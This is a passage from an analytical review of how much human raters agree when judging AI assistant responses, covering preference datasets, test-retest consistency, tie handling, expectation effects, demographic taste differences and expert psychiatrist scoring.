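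Underspecified requests and response style account for 63 per cent of the labels in MultiPref and 80 per cent in HelpSteer2. Refusals matter much more in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection meant to provoke harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than mistakes by raters, but their categories alone can't establish this. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and when three of the researchers labelled another 50 pairs from each collection, their agreement with one another had a kappa of just under 0.6. None of the ten categories covers raters who misread an answer or clicked carelessly. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a careless choice could easily be mistaken for a preference about style.

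### Taste or inconsistency

Asking people to judge the same text again measures their inconsistency directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9 per cent of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6 per cent of the time if they had called it slightly better. Not all the changes were reversals, since a switch to "about the same" also counted. People who often fail to repeat their own choices will sometimes disagree with others even without a lasting difference in preference.

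There is also evidence that raters value different things. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated what a rater perceives from how much weight the rater gives it. Seven people judged which of two answers was better overall and which had more of a particular quality, such as detail. On 21 cases where language models had disagreed, two people agreed on the individual qualities 92.8 per cent of the time, but on the overall winner only 57.6 per cent of the time.

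This human study was small, with only 55 comparisons of individual qualities across its hand-picked cases and two control cases. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern among 19 language models acting as judges. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the qualities on average. For one home-workout answer, the models split 11 to 8 on the winner, although all 19 found the same answer more specific. Agreement was weaker on some important qualities, including factual accuracy, on which models that chose different winners agreed only 64.2 per cent of the time. Disagreement about accuracy is at least partly about who is right, so differences in taste don't explain all the remaining variance.

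Individual raters can also have steady preferences between kinds of assistant, which are part of the rater-by-assistant interaction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), one of seven annotators favoured reasoning models (those that reason before answering) 70 to 80 per cent of the time on most qualities. Another preferred them overall in only 36.7 per cent of comparisons. All seven still agreed when one text was clearly better, whichever kind of model had written it.

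### Asking the same people in two ways

Disagreement might also depend on how researchers ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two answers. Half the prompts concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. The raters were 33 graduate students in computer science with an hour of training. Each student scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same answers in pairs. Two students judged each item, and the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

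When the students scored answers individually, any two of them gave an answer the same score 35.7 per cent of the time and were at least three points apart 9.8 per cent of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for these scores and 0.43 for the direct choices, which also recorded the strength of preference. To compare the formats more closely, Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out which answer each student's individual scores favoured.

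| Agreement about the better answer | Two students, individual scores | Two students, direct choice | One student, across both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, including "no preference" | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Anything except opposite winners | 86% | 81% | 88% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The two formats were about equally reliable here, although developers often prefer direct choices because they expect them to be more reliable. More surprisingly, the last column shows that a student who judged the same answers in both formats gave matching verdicts 60 per cent of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed when both made a direct choice.

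Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that the formats may measure different things, partly because students agreed with themselves across formats less than they agreed with one another within a format. This is true only after removing the items on which two students disagreed most, which raises agreement between students almost by definition. In the full data, students agreed with themselves more than with one another. No student repeated the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch between formats. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* saw an identical question twice and changed their answers about as often as these students did across formats.

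The items that caused strong disagreement also differed between formats. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would give a little over 0.1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone and that the design of the experiment matters more than the item. But with only two raters, whether an item looks ambiguous depends heavily on who they are and how they feel that day, so repeating the same format might also have produced a low overlap.

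They also replaced the human annotators with language models of up to eight billion parameters. Most pairs of models had a weighted kappa above 0.8, and fewer than 7 per cent of the ambiguous items were ambiguous for both models and people. This shows that small models disagree about different things from people, but a second group of students would have better tested how much the choice of human annotators matters.

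### Readers in place of the user

Some qualities of a conversation are harder to judge from a transcript than others. Müller and colleagues recruited 124 crowd workers for their study of film recommendations and kept 117 after removing those who failed attention checks, accepted a nonsensical dialogue or finished implausibly fast. The workers took the viewpoint of the person looking for a film and scored 18 qualities from 1 to 5, producing 1,053 sets of ratings for the 200 transcripts.

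| Quality | Reliability of one reader | Reliability of the mean of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Explanation of recommendations | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that readers can judge practical results fairly well but have trouble judging social qualities. The material may explain part of this contrast. Both speakers in every transcript were people, so there was little real variation in humanness to detect. The dialogues also rarely contained detailed explanations, which may have lowered the reliability for that quality. Reliability for humanness might be much higher with transcripts that mixed stiff and natural assistants.

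Ratings of many of the 18 qualities also rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust, and the intentions to use the system and buy what it recommends formed one closely related group, and accuracy, usefulness and ease of use belonged to another. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, meaning that readers form one overall impression and it influences every answer. That is plausible when someone answers 18 questions about one short conversation. However, a speaker who recommends suitable films may also really be more useful and trustworthy. Telling the two explanations apart would require transcripts in which these qualities vary independently.

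Even the most reliable readers in this study may be poor substitutes for users. The study compares readers with one another and has no ratings from the people who had the conversations. Even a stable average of several readers may miss something that annoyed the user.

### Why published agreement rates differ so much

Published agreement rates for similar tasks range from about 60 to more than 90 per cent. Much of this variation comes from how researchers treat ties. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compares people with LLM judges, language models that assess answers in a person's place. Six models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better answer in each pair or called a tie.

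The first two columns below give the published rates for the first question in each conversation. In the third column, the MT-Bench figure is an estimate calculated from those rates and the numbers of votes, and the figure for the students is published.

| Who judged | Ties kept | Ties dropped | Only opposite winners count as disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, two people | 63% | 81% | about 87% |
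| MT-Bench, a person and GPT-4 | 66% | 85% | about 90% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, two students making direct choices | 59% | – | 81% |

The MT-Bench rates in each row come from the same votes. Two people chose opposite winners in about 13 per cent of comparisons. In about a quarter, one person called a tie and the other named a winner. Dropping ties removes all of the cases in that second group, and a third of the data in total. It also raises the agreement expected from random guessing from 33 to 50 per cent. The gap between 81 per cent agreement without ties and 63 per cent with them is therefore less impressive than it looks, although the 81 per cent is still further above chance.

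Measured agreement can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two LLM judges agreed on 30.5 per cent of one set of comparisons, but on 86.5 per cent if a tie counted as agreement with any verdict.

Ties lower agreement between people and LLM judges in particular because the two use them differently. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found that people called ties more often than GPT-4 or Claude did. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25 per cent of single-turn queries. If people call ties on a quarter of pairs and a judge never does, their agreement can't exceed 75 per cent, however well the judge picks winners. The MT-Bench study also recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers were swapped. Such a tie could reflect the order of the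 answers rather than the lack of preference that a person's tie usually indicates.

The rule for combining several people's votes can also change how often groups of raters appear to disagree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the verdicts of the two crowd workers and two experts who judged each pair of answers in MultiPref. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of pairs, which left them with no majority verdict. The crowd and the experts chose opposite winners on 2.5 per cent of pairs when splits counted as ties, but on 29.8 per cent when splits were settled in favour of the first answer. On pairs where both groups were unanimous, and no rule was needed, they chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. That is probably lower than the true rate, because unanimous pairs tend to be easier.

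Some datasets have high agreement because their creators removed disagreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included dropping untrusted raters and those who often disagreed with others, and to 0.791 after further processing. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which collected direct choices between responses, kept the three most similar judgements for each task and dropped tasks where even these were far apart, which brought kappa to 0.843. Dropping tasks without an overall preference raised it to 0.878. Such selection would raise agreement even among random ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed only the 10 to 13 per cent of items with the largest disagreements, and their kappas rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and from 0.43 to 0.72.

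Some of this filtering is reasonable, since some raters are careless and developers want clear training examples. But the final kappa describes the filtered dataset, and a new pair of raters judging new answers should not expect to match it. Zhang and colleagues kept the disputed HelpSteer2 items and found a kappa of 0.389. Their figure measures agreement on preferences between answers, while the 0.791 measures agreement on scores of single answers, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

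Raters agree more when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.9 per cent of the time on whether a response contained one specified violation, with a kappa of 0.76. They did not have to weigh accuracy against length or tone, as raters judging overall quality must.

Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 and people agreed about 70 per cent of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly always when one was much stronger. Jha found no such trend in MultiPref, where crowd and expert verdicts differed on about half the pairs whether the models were close or far apart. MultiPref's narrower range of models may explain the difference. Its six models spanned only about 20 percentage points in win rate, while MT-Bench included both GPT-4 and the far weaker LLaMA-13B.

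The wide range of models may also help explain the unusually high agreement in Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), *TaP*, where three doctoral students agreed on 77 to 80 per cent of 300 pairs, even with ties allowed. The answers came from a pool of 65 models of very different sizes, and the researchers picked dissimilar answers for each prompt. The students also had similar backgrounds, since all three were native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science.

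### Nine raters in almost perfect agreement

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports far higher agreement than any of these studies. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939.

The contrast with MT-Bench is smaller than it first appears, because a correlation and a percentage of matching verdicts measure agreement differently. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters with a correlation of 0.967 would put two randomly chosen answers in the same order about 92 per cent of the time. The 81 per cent agreement on MT-Bench would correspond to a correlation of about 0.83. However, the MT-Bench figure leaves out ties, and the raters there compared answers to the same question, which is harder than telling a good answer to one question from a bad answer to another.

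The answers probably explain some of the agreement. They came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model by current standards, and half were 77 characters or shorter. Length and format, the most common causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, had little room to vary. Many questions were about facts, mathematics or reasoning, where an answer is often plainly right or wrong.

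If the answers fell into a clearly good group and a clearly bad one, raters' scores could easily show a high correlation. Suppose half the answers deserve about 90 and half about 10, and each rater's scores vary around those values with a standard deviation of 7. Two raters' scores would then correlate at about 0.97 even if their rankings within each group were unrelated.

In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two annotators scored matching and non-matching pairs of records, and their scores had a correlation of 0.985. The average score was 9.8 for matches and about 1.9 for non-matches. LLM judges' scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.86 or more over all the pairs, but at only 0.23 to 0.41 among the matches when the prompt revealed the labels.

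Two details of Tiwari's results don't fit this explanation well. A fifth of the questions were writing tasks, for which taste should matter more, yet no two raters' overall agreement was below 0.939. The two LLM judges also correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340. Both judges were small, but even small models should have done better if most answers had been obviously good or bad.

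The raters also used the scale almost identically. Tiwari gives an ICC(2,k) of 0.996 for the mean of the nine, which implies about 0.965 for a single rater. The average correlation, which ignores severity, is nearly the same, so the raters must have differed very little in severity. Nine people working independently on a 100-point scale would normally deduct different numbers of points for, say, a correct answer with poor grammar.

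Detailed scoring instructions could produce such uniformity. The LLM judges had a rubric that described each band of about 20 points, and if the human raters used it too, they may have shared an idea of what a 30 or a 70 meant. Training the raters together, or letting them discuss the answers as they scored, would have a similar effect. Tiwari does not say who the raters were or how they were trained, so we cannot tell which of these applied. It would be useful to check the correlation within each type of question, because right and wrong answers could not easily explain a figure near 0.97 for the writing tasks alone.

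## Expectations, temperament and rating habits

Raters who see the same text can still differ in what they expect of it, how easily they are pleased, and how carefully they rate. Expectations are the easiest of these to study, because researchers can change them by describing the same assistant in different ways.

### An experiment with misleading descriptions

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied the description that 162 online workers in the United States read before using a model. Each worker used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. The description was a landing page for the weakest, middle or strongest of the three models from the same company. It gave the model's name and release year and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity from 1 to 4.

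The researchers paired pages with models at random, so a third of the workers read about a stronger model than the one they used (oversold), a third about a weaker one (undersold), and a third about the model they used (matched).

Everyone then worked with the assistant on three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases for sets of letters such as CRTW. They rated the assistant before the first task and after the last. The last column below gives Cohen's *d*, the gap between the oversold and undersold groups divided by the typical spread within a group.

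| Rating before use | Oversold | Matched | Undersold | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

Both gaps are statistically significant, but they are smaller than the full effect of the page, because a third of the oversold group and a third of the undersold group read the same page, the one for the middle model. At this stage participants knew the assistant only from the page, so the gap between readers of the pages for the strongest and weakest models should be 1.5 times as large, or about 0.4 points for usefulness and 1 point for intelligence.

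Even so, the page explains only about 5 per cent of the variance in the first ratings of usefulness and 15 per cent in those of intelligence. People who had read the same page gave widely different scores before typing anything.

### Whether the gap lasted

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed with use but did not fully close. The paper reports how much each group's ratings changed: the undersold group's rose, the oversold group's fell, and the matched group's fell slightly. These changes show that the gap narrowed. The paper gives no average ratings after use for the three groups and no significance test of the difference between them, so it doesn't establish that any gap remained.

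The paper also shows that ratings changed more when the page was further from the truth, even after accounting for the model people actually used. But the same pattern would appear if the page no longer affected ratings once people had used the model. Suppose everyone who used a certain model ended up giving it 4, whatever they had read. Someone who started at 4.5 would drop half a point, and someone who started at 3.5 would gain as much.

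The groups also used different models. Two-thirds of the oversold group had their company's weakest model and none had its strongest, while two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest and none had the weakest. If the final ratings depended only on the model, the undersold group should have given higher ones. A fairer test would compare the final ratings of people who used the same model after reading different pages. The experiment has 18 people for each combination of real and advertised strength, enough for at least a rough version of this test.

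### Work quality and changed impressions

GPT-5 graded what the participants produced. Stronger models led to better work (p = 0.003), while the page made no significant difference (p = 0.51). In a regression that included both, moving from undersold to matched, or from matched to oversold, was associated with about a third as much improvement as moving up one level of model. That estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the results don't rule out an effect of the page on quality.

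Expectations may also have changed the conversations. On the letter task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages and submitted phrases closer to the assistant's own wording, while undersold participants more often built on its suggestions. The effect of the page can't be separated from the effect of the model here either, because people with a weak model have more reason to keep asking for another try.

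Morabito and colleagues then looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The figures below give the difference in rating change, in standard deviations, associated with a one standard deviation increase in each predictor. Confidence means participants' belief that they could do the tasks well with the assistant.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
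|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the assistant met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Only the figures for quality are not significant. The paper concludes that people's impressions change with the experience of using the assistant, not with its output. This may be partly true, but the study measured quality much less well than the other two predictors. GPT-5's grades had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the mean of three human raters, who correlated with one another at about the same level. This implies that a grade on one task would correlate at roughly 0.4 with the mean rating of a very large panel, so a real link between quality and impressions would appear less than half as strong as it was. Averaging the three tasks reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

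Asking people whether an assistant met their expectations is also close to asking whether their opinion of it improved. Morabito and colleagues argue that the two measures are distinct because participants answered them at different times and on different scales. The measures are therefore not duplicates, but a person pleased with the session would still tend to answer both favourably. The gain in confidence is more informative because it concerns the user's own ability.

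Meeting expectations on the last task, the letter, had the strongest link with the final ratings. It predicted the changes at 0.50 and 0.47, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the job message. People may have been judging mostly by what they had just done. The letter was also the most open-ended task, which could also explain the link. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone did the tasks in the same order.

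### Ratings with the name hidden

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, which rank models by users' votes. They argue that these votes reflect how expectations were managed at least as much as they reflect the model. But on Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these leaderboards, voters compare two answers without seeing which models wrote them or any description that could raise or lower expectations. A voter's general optimism about AI applies to both answers, so, like severity, it doesn't affect which one the voter chooses.

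The experiment can't show otherwise, because each participant rated only one named assistant. As the paper says, hiding names works only if voters can't recognise a model from its style. Some may be able to, but the experiment doesn't measure how often.

The findings apply more directly to ratings inside a branded product and to satisfaction surveys, where people know which assistant they are using. Leaderboards may contribute to their expectations. Morabito and colleagues took the reasoning and creativity scores on their landing pages from a public leaderboard.

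### The first assistant someone used

People also form expectations from other assistants they have used. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 active users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Of these, 139 rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT from 1 to 5. The 100 whose first AI tool was ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, and the 39 who had tried a competitor first gave it an average of 2.82.

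Awan and colleagues think this gap of 1.34 points fits an anchoring effect, in which the first assistant sets the standard for later ones, but they say a one-off survey can't establish the cause. The comparison was exploratory, and they did not correct for the other comparisons they ran.

Self-selection could produce the same gap. The survey covered assistants that people had used in the past six months, so it missed anyone who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and stopped using it before then. Others may have started elsewhere because ChatGPT didn't appeal to them, and may now use it only for occasional tasks. Only 12 of the 139 said they had switched to ChatGPT from another main assistant, so at least 27 of the 39 who started elsewhere had not, and many of them may still prefer something else.

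The size of the gap is another reason to suspect self-selection. The gap accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance in ChatGPT's ratings. In the landing-page experiment, the strongest page raised ratings of usefulness by only about 0.4 points over the weakest, also on a five-point scale, before people had any experience to correct the effect. A first exposure would need more than three times that effect to explain the whole gap, though the questions differ and years of habit may matter more than one page. Assigning newcomers a first assistant at random, and later having them all rate the same one, would show how much of the gap is anchoring.

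### Temperament and taste in style

Some differences between raters have little to do with any particular assistant. Before today's chat assistants existed, Papangelis and colleagues measured users' personalities through a story told by an experimental voice assistant. At one point the assistant described seeing someone who looked sad and asked whether the user would have gone over to them. Agreeableness was linked to higher ratings (p = 0.02), while the link with extraversion was weaker and not statistically significant. Together the two traits explained 4.5 per cent of the variance in ratings.

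The true share could be higher. The story had only two questions about agreeableness, and people's answers to the two were not very consistent, which usually makes a relationship look weaker. The sample is also selective. Of 760 users, 307 left a rating, and the analysis covers the 195 who also chose to hear the story and gave usable answers. People who accepted the story rated their conversations 3.63 on average, compared with 3.00 for those who declined.

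Agreeable people may give higher scores because they are lenient, or because they cooperate more and so have better conversations. Papangelis and colleagues think leniency is more likely, but say someone would have to review the conversations to check.

Unlike leniency, taste in style can change which assistant a person prefers. In *Evaluating Subjective Feedback for Internet of Things Dialogues* (Gordon, Georgila and colleagues), an older study of assistants that control household devices, 199 people ranked short written dialogues and explained their rankings. Some liked replies such as "roger that" because they gave the assistant personality, while others found them irritating and wanted plain confirmation. The two groups were almost equal in size, with 27 people mentioning personality and 28 mentioning formality.

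Most of the 199 mentioned neither, so strong feelings about tone may be uncommon. Misunderstandings were mentioned by 151 people, and nobody liked them. This suggests that raters agree more about failures than about tone, at least when the failure is obvious.

People also disagree about what an assistant should be for. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the user's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Part of the difference in spread comes from the scale, since averages near 90 leave little room for higher ratings.

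These stated priorities may have limited influence on ratings. When the same people later rated how well an assistant had done on each quality, their ratings correlated only weakly with the importance they had given that quality. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the model or the task design could explain this.

### Age, politics and ethnicity

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared groups on a much larger scale in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side, and then picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers then ranked 28 models for each group.

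A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Because the models' names were hidden, reputation is unlikely to explain these differences.

Rank positions can exaggerate differences in taste. Many of the lower models were too close to separate statistically, so a very small change in votes could move one several places. Each group's ranking is also an estimate, so some differences between groups would appear by chance even if their preferences were the same. Petrova and colleagues used a model that reduces these chance differences by pulling the group estimates towards the overall result. Chance is also a poor explanation for why age mattered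 about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

A more serious complication is that participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have preferred different models because they asked for different things. In the score model, some of the apparent rater-by-assistant interaction could be assistant-by-task interaction. Having both age groups judge the same conversations would separate the two.

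Group averages also leave out differences between a group's members. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested how well language models could predict individual people's judgements of texts. Models that learned from a person's earlier ratings usually did better than models given only that person's demographic details. The texts were not answers from assistants, but two people of the same age and background probably differ in their taste in assistants too.

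How much individual taste matters in practice is less clear. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned for *PRISM-X* and compared models without knowing which was which. They preferred a model trained on everyone's earlier ratings to a generic one, but training it further to suit each person added little. Perhaps most of what people like is shared. But tastes may also have changed in two years, and the original study collected only about 45 ratings per person, on answers of roughly 50 words or fewer, which may be too little to learn someone's taste from.

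### The same person, asked twice

The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows roughly how often inconsistency alone can make people disagree. Over all 75 comparisons, counting both strong and slight preferences, people chose the same answer again 68 per cent of the time. Two people with the same taste and the same inconsistency should also agree on only about 68 per cent of these comparisons, so disagreement on a third of them is not evidence of different tastes.

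With so few comparisons, the true figure could be between about 57 and 79 per cent, and the ten people who returned for the test may not be typical of the 87 in the study.

Numerical scores show similar instability. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how alike two model responses were, up to a maximum of 5, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. About a quarter of the scores changed, even though judging similarity probably depends less on taste than judging quality does.

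These annotators were paying attention. The study included pairs of identical responses, which should get the maximum score, and the annotators gave it in 46 of 48 judgements. This suggests that conscientious people change their scores too, and that removing careless raters won't remove all the noise. It doesn't prove that the annotators took equal care over every pair, because identical texts are easy to spot.

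### Careless raters

Studies remove very different shares of their data for lack of effort.

| Study | Reason for removal | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Incomplete pairs, failed attention checks, other abnormal behaviour | 15.5% of judgements |
| Morabito and colleagues | Ignoring the task or barely using the assistant | 5.8% of participants |
| Petrova and colleagues | Three warnings for low-effort messages | Under 1.6% of participants |

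The first figure includes unfinished work, and the last covers only people who kept typing things like single words after a language model had warned them, so the figures don't show that one group was ten times as careless as another. Someone could also write thoughtful messages and then pick a winner at random without triggering a warning.

A few users who pick scores at random can add a lot of variance. In the document-writing task in *SimulatorArena*, most assistants averaged about 8.5 out of 10, and the standard deviation between users of the same assistant was roughly 1.3. If 6 per cent of users had instead picked a number from 1 to 10 at random, the variance would have risen from about 1.7 to 2.6. Most of that increase would come from the low scores, which are far from everyone else's.

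Careless raters who all click the highest score to finish quickly will agree with one another and with satisfied users, so carelessness doesn't always increase disagreement. Awan and colleagues therefore removed anyone who gave the same answer to every question about an assistant or finished the survey in under three minutes. The first rule can also remove raters whose identical answers were sincere.

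### Testing whether a rater's deviations recur

A split-half test shows whether a rater differs from other raters in a lasting way or only through temporary lapses. Researchers randomly split the items a person rated into two halves and measure how far the person's scores differ from other people's in each half. If the same deviations appear in both halves, they are not random.

Suppose two raters score short and long answers. The invented figures below show how far each rater's average is above or below the other raters' average for the same answers.

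| | First half: short answers | First half: long answers | Second half: short answers | Second half: long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater P | +1.2 | −0.8 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Rater Q | +1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 | +0.6 |

Both raters seem to prefer short answers in the first half, but only P does in the second, so Q's apparent preference was probably chance.

*Too Categorical to be Human* applies this test to ratings of emotional situations. In the study, 72 people each rated 30 short scenarios on 17 qualities, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it would take. Agreement was modest. The average of the roughly four people who rated each scenario had a reliability of 0.44, which implies about 0.18 for one person. These figures alone don't show that the ratings are mostly noise.

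Yet people tended to deviate in similar ways across scenarios. The researchers correlated each person's average deviation on the 17 qualities in one half of the scenarios with the same person's deviations in the other half, and found a correlation of 0.66. When they shuffled the raters' identities, so that the two halves came from different people, the correlation fell to about zero.

Removing each person's overall average left the correlation at 0.66, and also removing differences in how widely people spread their scores raised it to 0.69. The result therefore reflects consistent differences in which qualities people saw in a situation, rather than differences in severity or use of the scale.

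A correlation of 0.66 does not mean that two-thirds of each deviation is steady. Averaging over many scenarios cancels much of the noise before the researchers compare the halves. If $v$ is the variance of the steady part of a deviation, $e$ the variance of the rest, and $n$ the number of scenarios in each half, then approximately

$$r = \frac{v}{v + e/n}$$

If each participant had rated all 30 scenarios, each half would have 15, and the steady part would make up about 11 per cent of the variance in a single deviation. But participants could skip scenarios, and the researchers removed low-quality responses. The number of ratings left suggests an average closer to seven scenarios per half, which would put the steady part at about 22 per cent. On either estimate, most of the difference between one person's rating of a scenario and other people's does not recur, although the part that does becomes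 easy to see over many ratings.

These percentages apply to emotional situations and may be quite different for assistants. The test also can't distinguish considered judgement from careless habit, because someone who always clicks the middle of the scale will deviate from others in much the same way in both halves.

The test can be applied to assistants only if several people rate the same large set of answers. The PRISM data include many ratings per person, but participants wrote their own prompts, so no two people rated the same answers. Comparing users' ratings of separate conversations on the same tasks would again mix differences in their standards with differences in how they talk to assistants.

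## When the raters are experts

In recent studies, agreement between expert raters who share a scoring guide, or rubric, ranges from almost none to strong. Much of that range seems to depend on the rubric's criteria and how much the rated answers differ. Specialist training and a rubric should remove some of the differences between raters, because experts should notice the same errors and the rubric defines each score. Developers of health assistants rely on this consistency when they treat a few clinicians' scores as ground truth.

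### Three psychiatrists, one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score language models' answers to messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote 90 messages, nine for each of ten risks, such as the model supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user hints that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate", while another says outright that drinking is ruining their work. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, for 360 responses in total.

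The psychiatrists had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience. They spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric, scoring practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then scored all 360 responses alone on eight factors, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
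| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Harm: how likely | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Harm: how serious | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
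| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICC pooled over all the factors was 0.269, so only about 27 per cent of the variance reflected differences between the responses. Jafari and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists still gave an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor.

The individual scores were closer together than you would expect from these figures. On average, a psychiatrist's score lay about half a point from the mean of the three. For comparison, the average deviation is 0.44 when two raters give a response 4 and the third gives it 5. Most responses also scored fairly well, which narrowed the range of scores and lowered the ICC.

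Much of the disagreement was also consistent from one response to the next. If each psychiatrist had given every response their own average score for each factor, the average deviation would still have been about 0.32, compared with the observed value of about 0.52. Differences in how high each psychiatrist scored each factor could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement.

### One score, two questions

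The boundaries factor covers whether a response makes an AI's limits clear and recommends professional help when the user needs it. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92 per cent) a 2 on this factor. In an interview, C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the assistant was an AI, which few responses included. Another psychiatrist accepted a referral to professional help instead.

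The rubric partly explains this disagreement, although Jafari and colleagues argue that it was a difference of principle and that nobody had misunderstood the rubric. A 2 is reserved for responses that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 for those that state their role clearly and recommend professional care when warranted. A response that never mentions being an AI, diagnoses nothing and suggests seeing a doctor fits half of each description, so C could cite the rubric to justify a 2 and A could cite it to justify a 4.

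Splitting the factor into two questions, one about disclosure and one about referral, would probably remove much of this disagreement. The psychiatrists might still differ on how much a missing disclosure matters, but readers could see from the scores where they differed. Averaging the two psychiatrists' scores hides the disagreement. The mean of a 2 and a 4 is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice, and neither psychiatrist thought that described the response.

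When A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases (96 per cent). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because C gave a 2 in 92 per cent of all cases, so we would expect about 157 such cases even if the two sets of scores were unrelated.

Jafari and colleagues take the alpha of −0.203 to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. That is true of the raters' general levels, but it does not mean that C disliked the particular responses that A liked. If three raters each picked a different score and gave it to every response, alpha would be about −0.5, even though none of them was reacting to the responses. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the raters did agree a little about which responses were better. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that without the differences in level, one-rater agreement on boundaries would be around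 0.3, which is well above 0.087 but still poor.

### Which way the harm scales run

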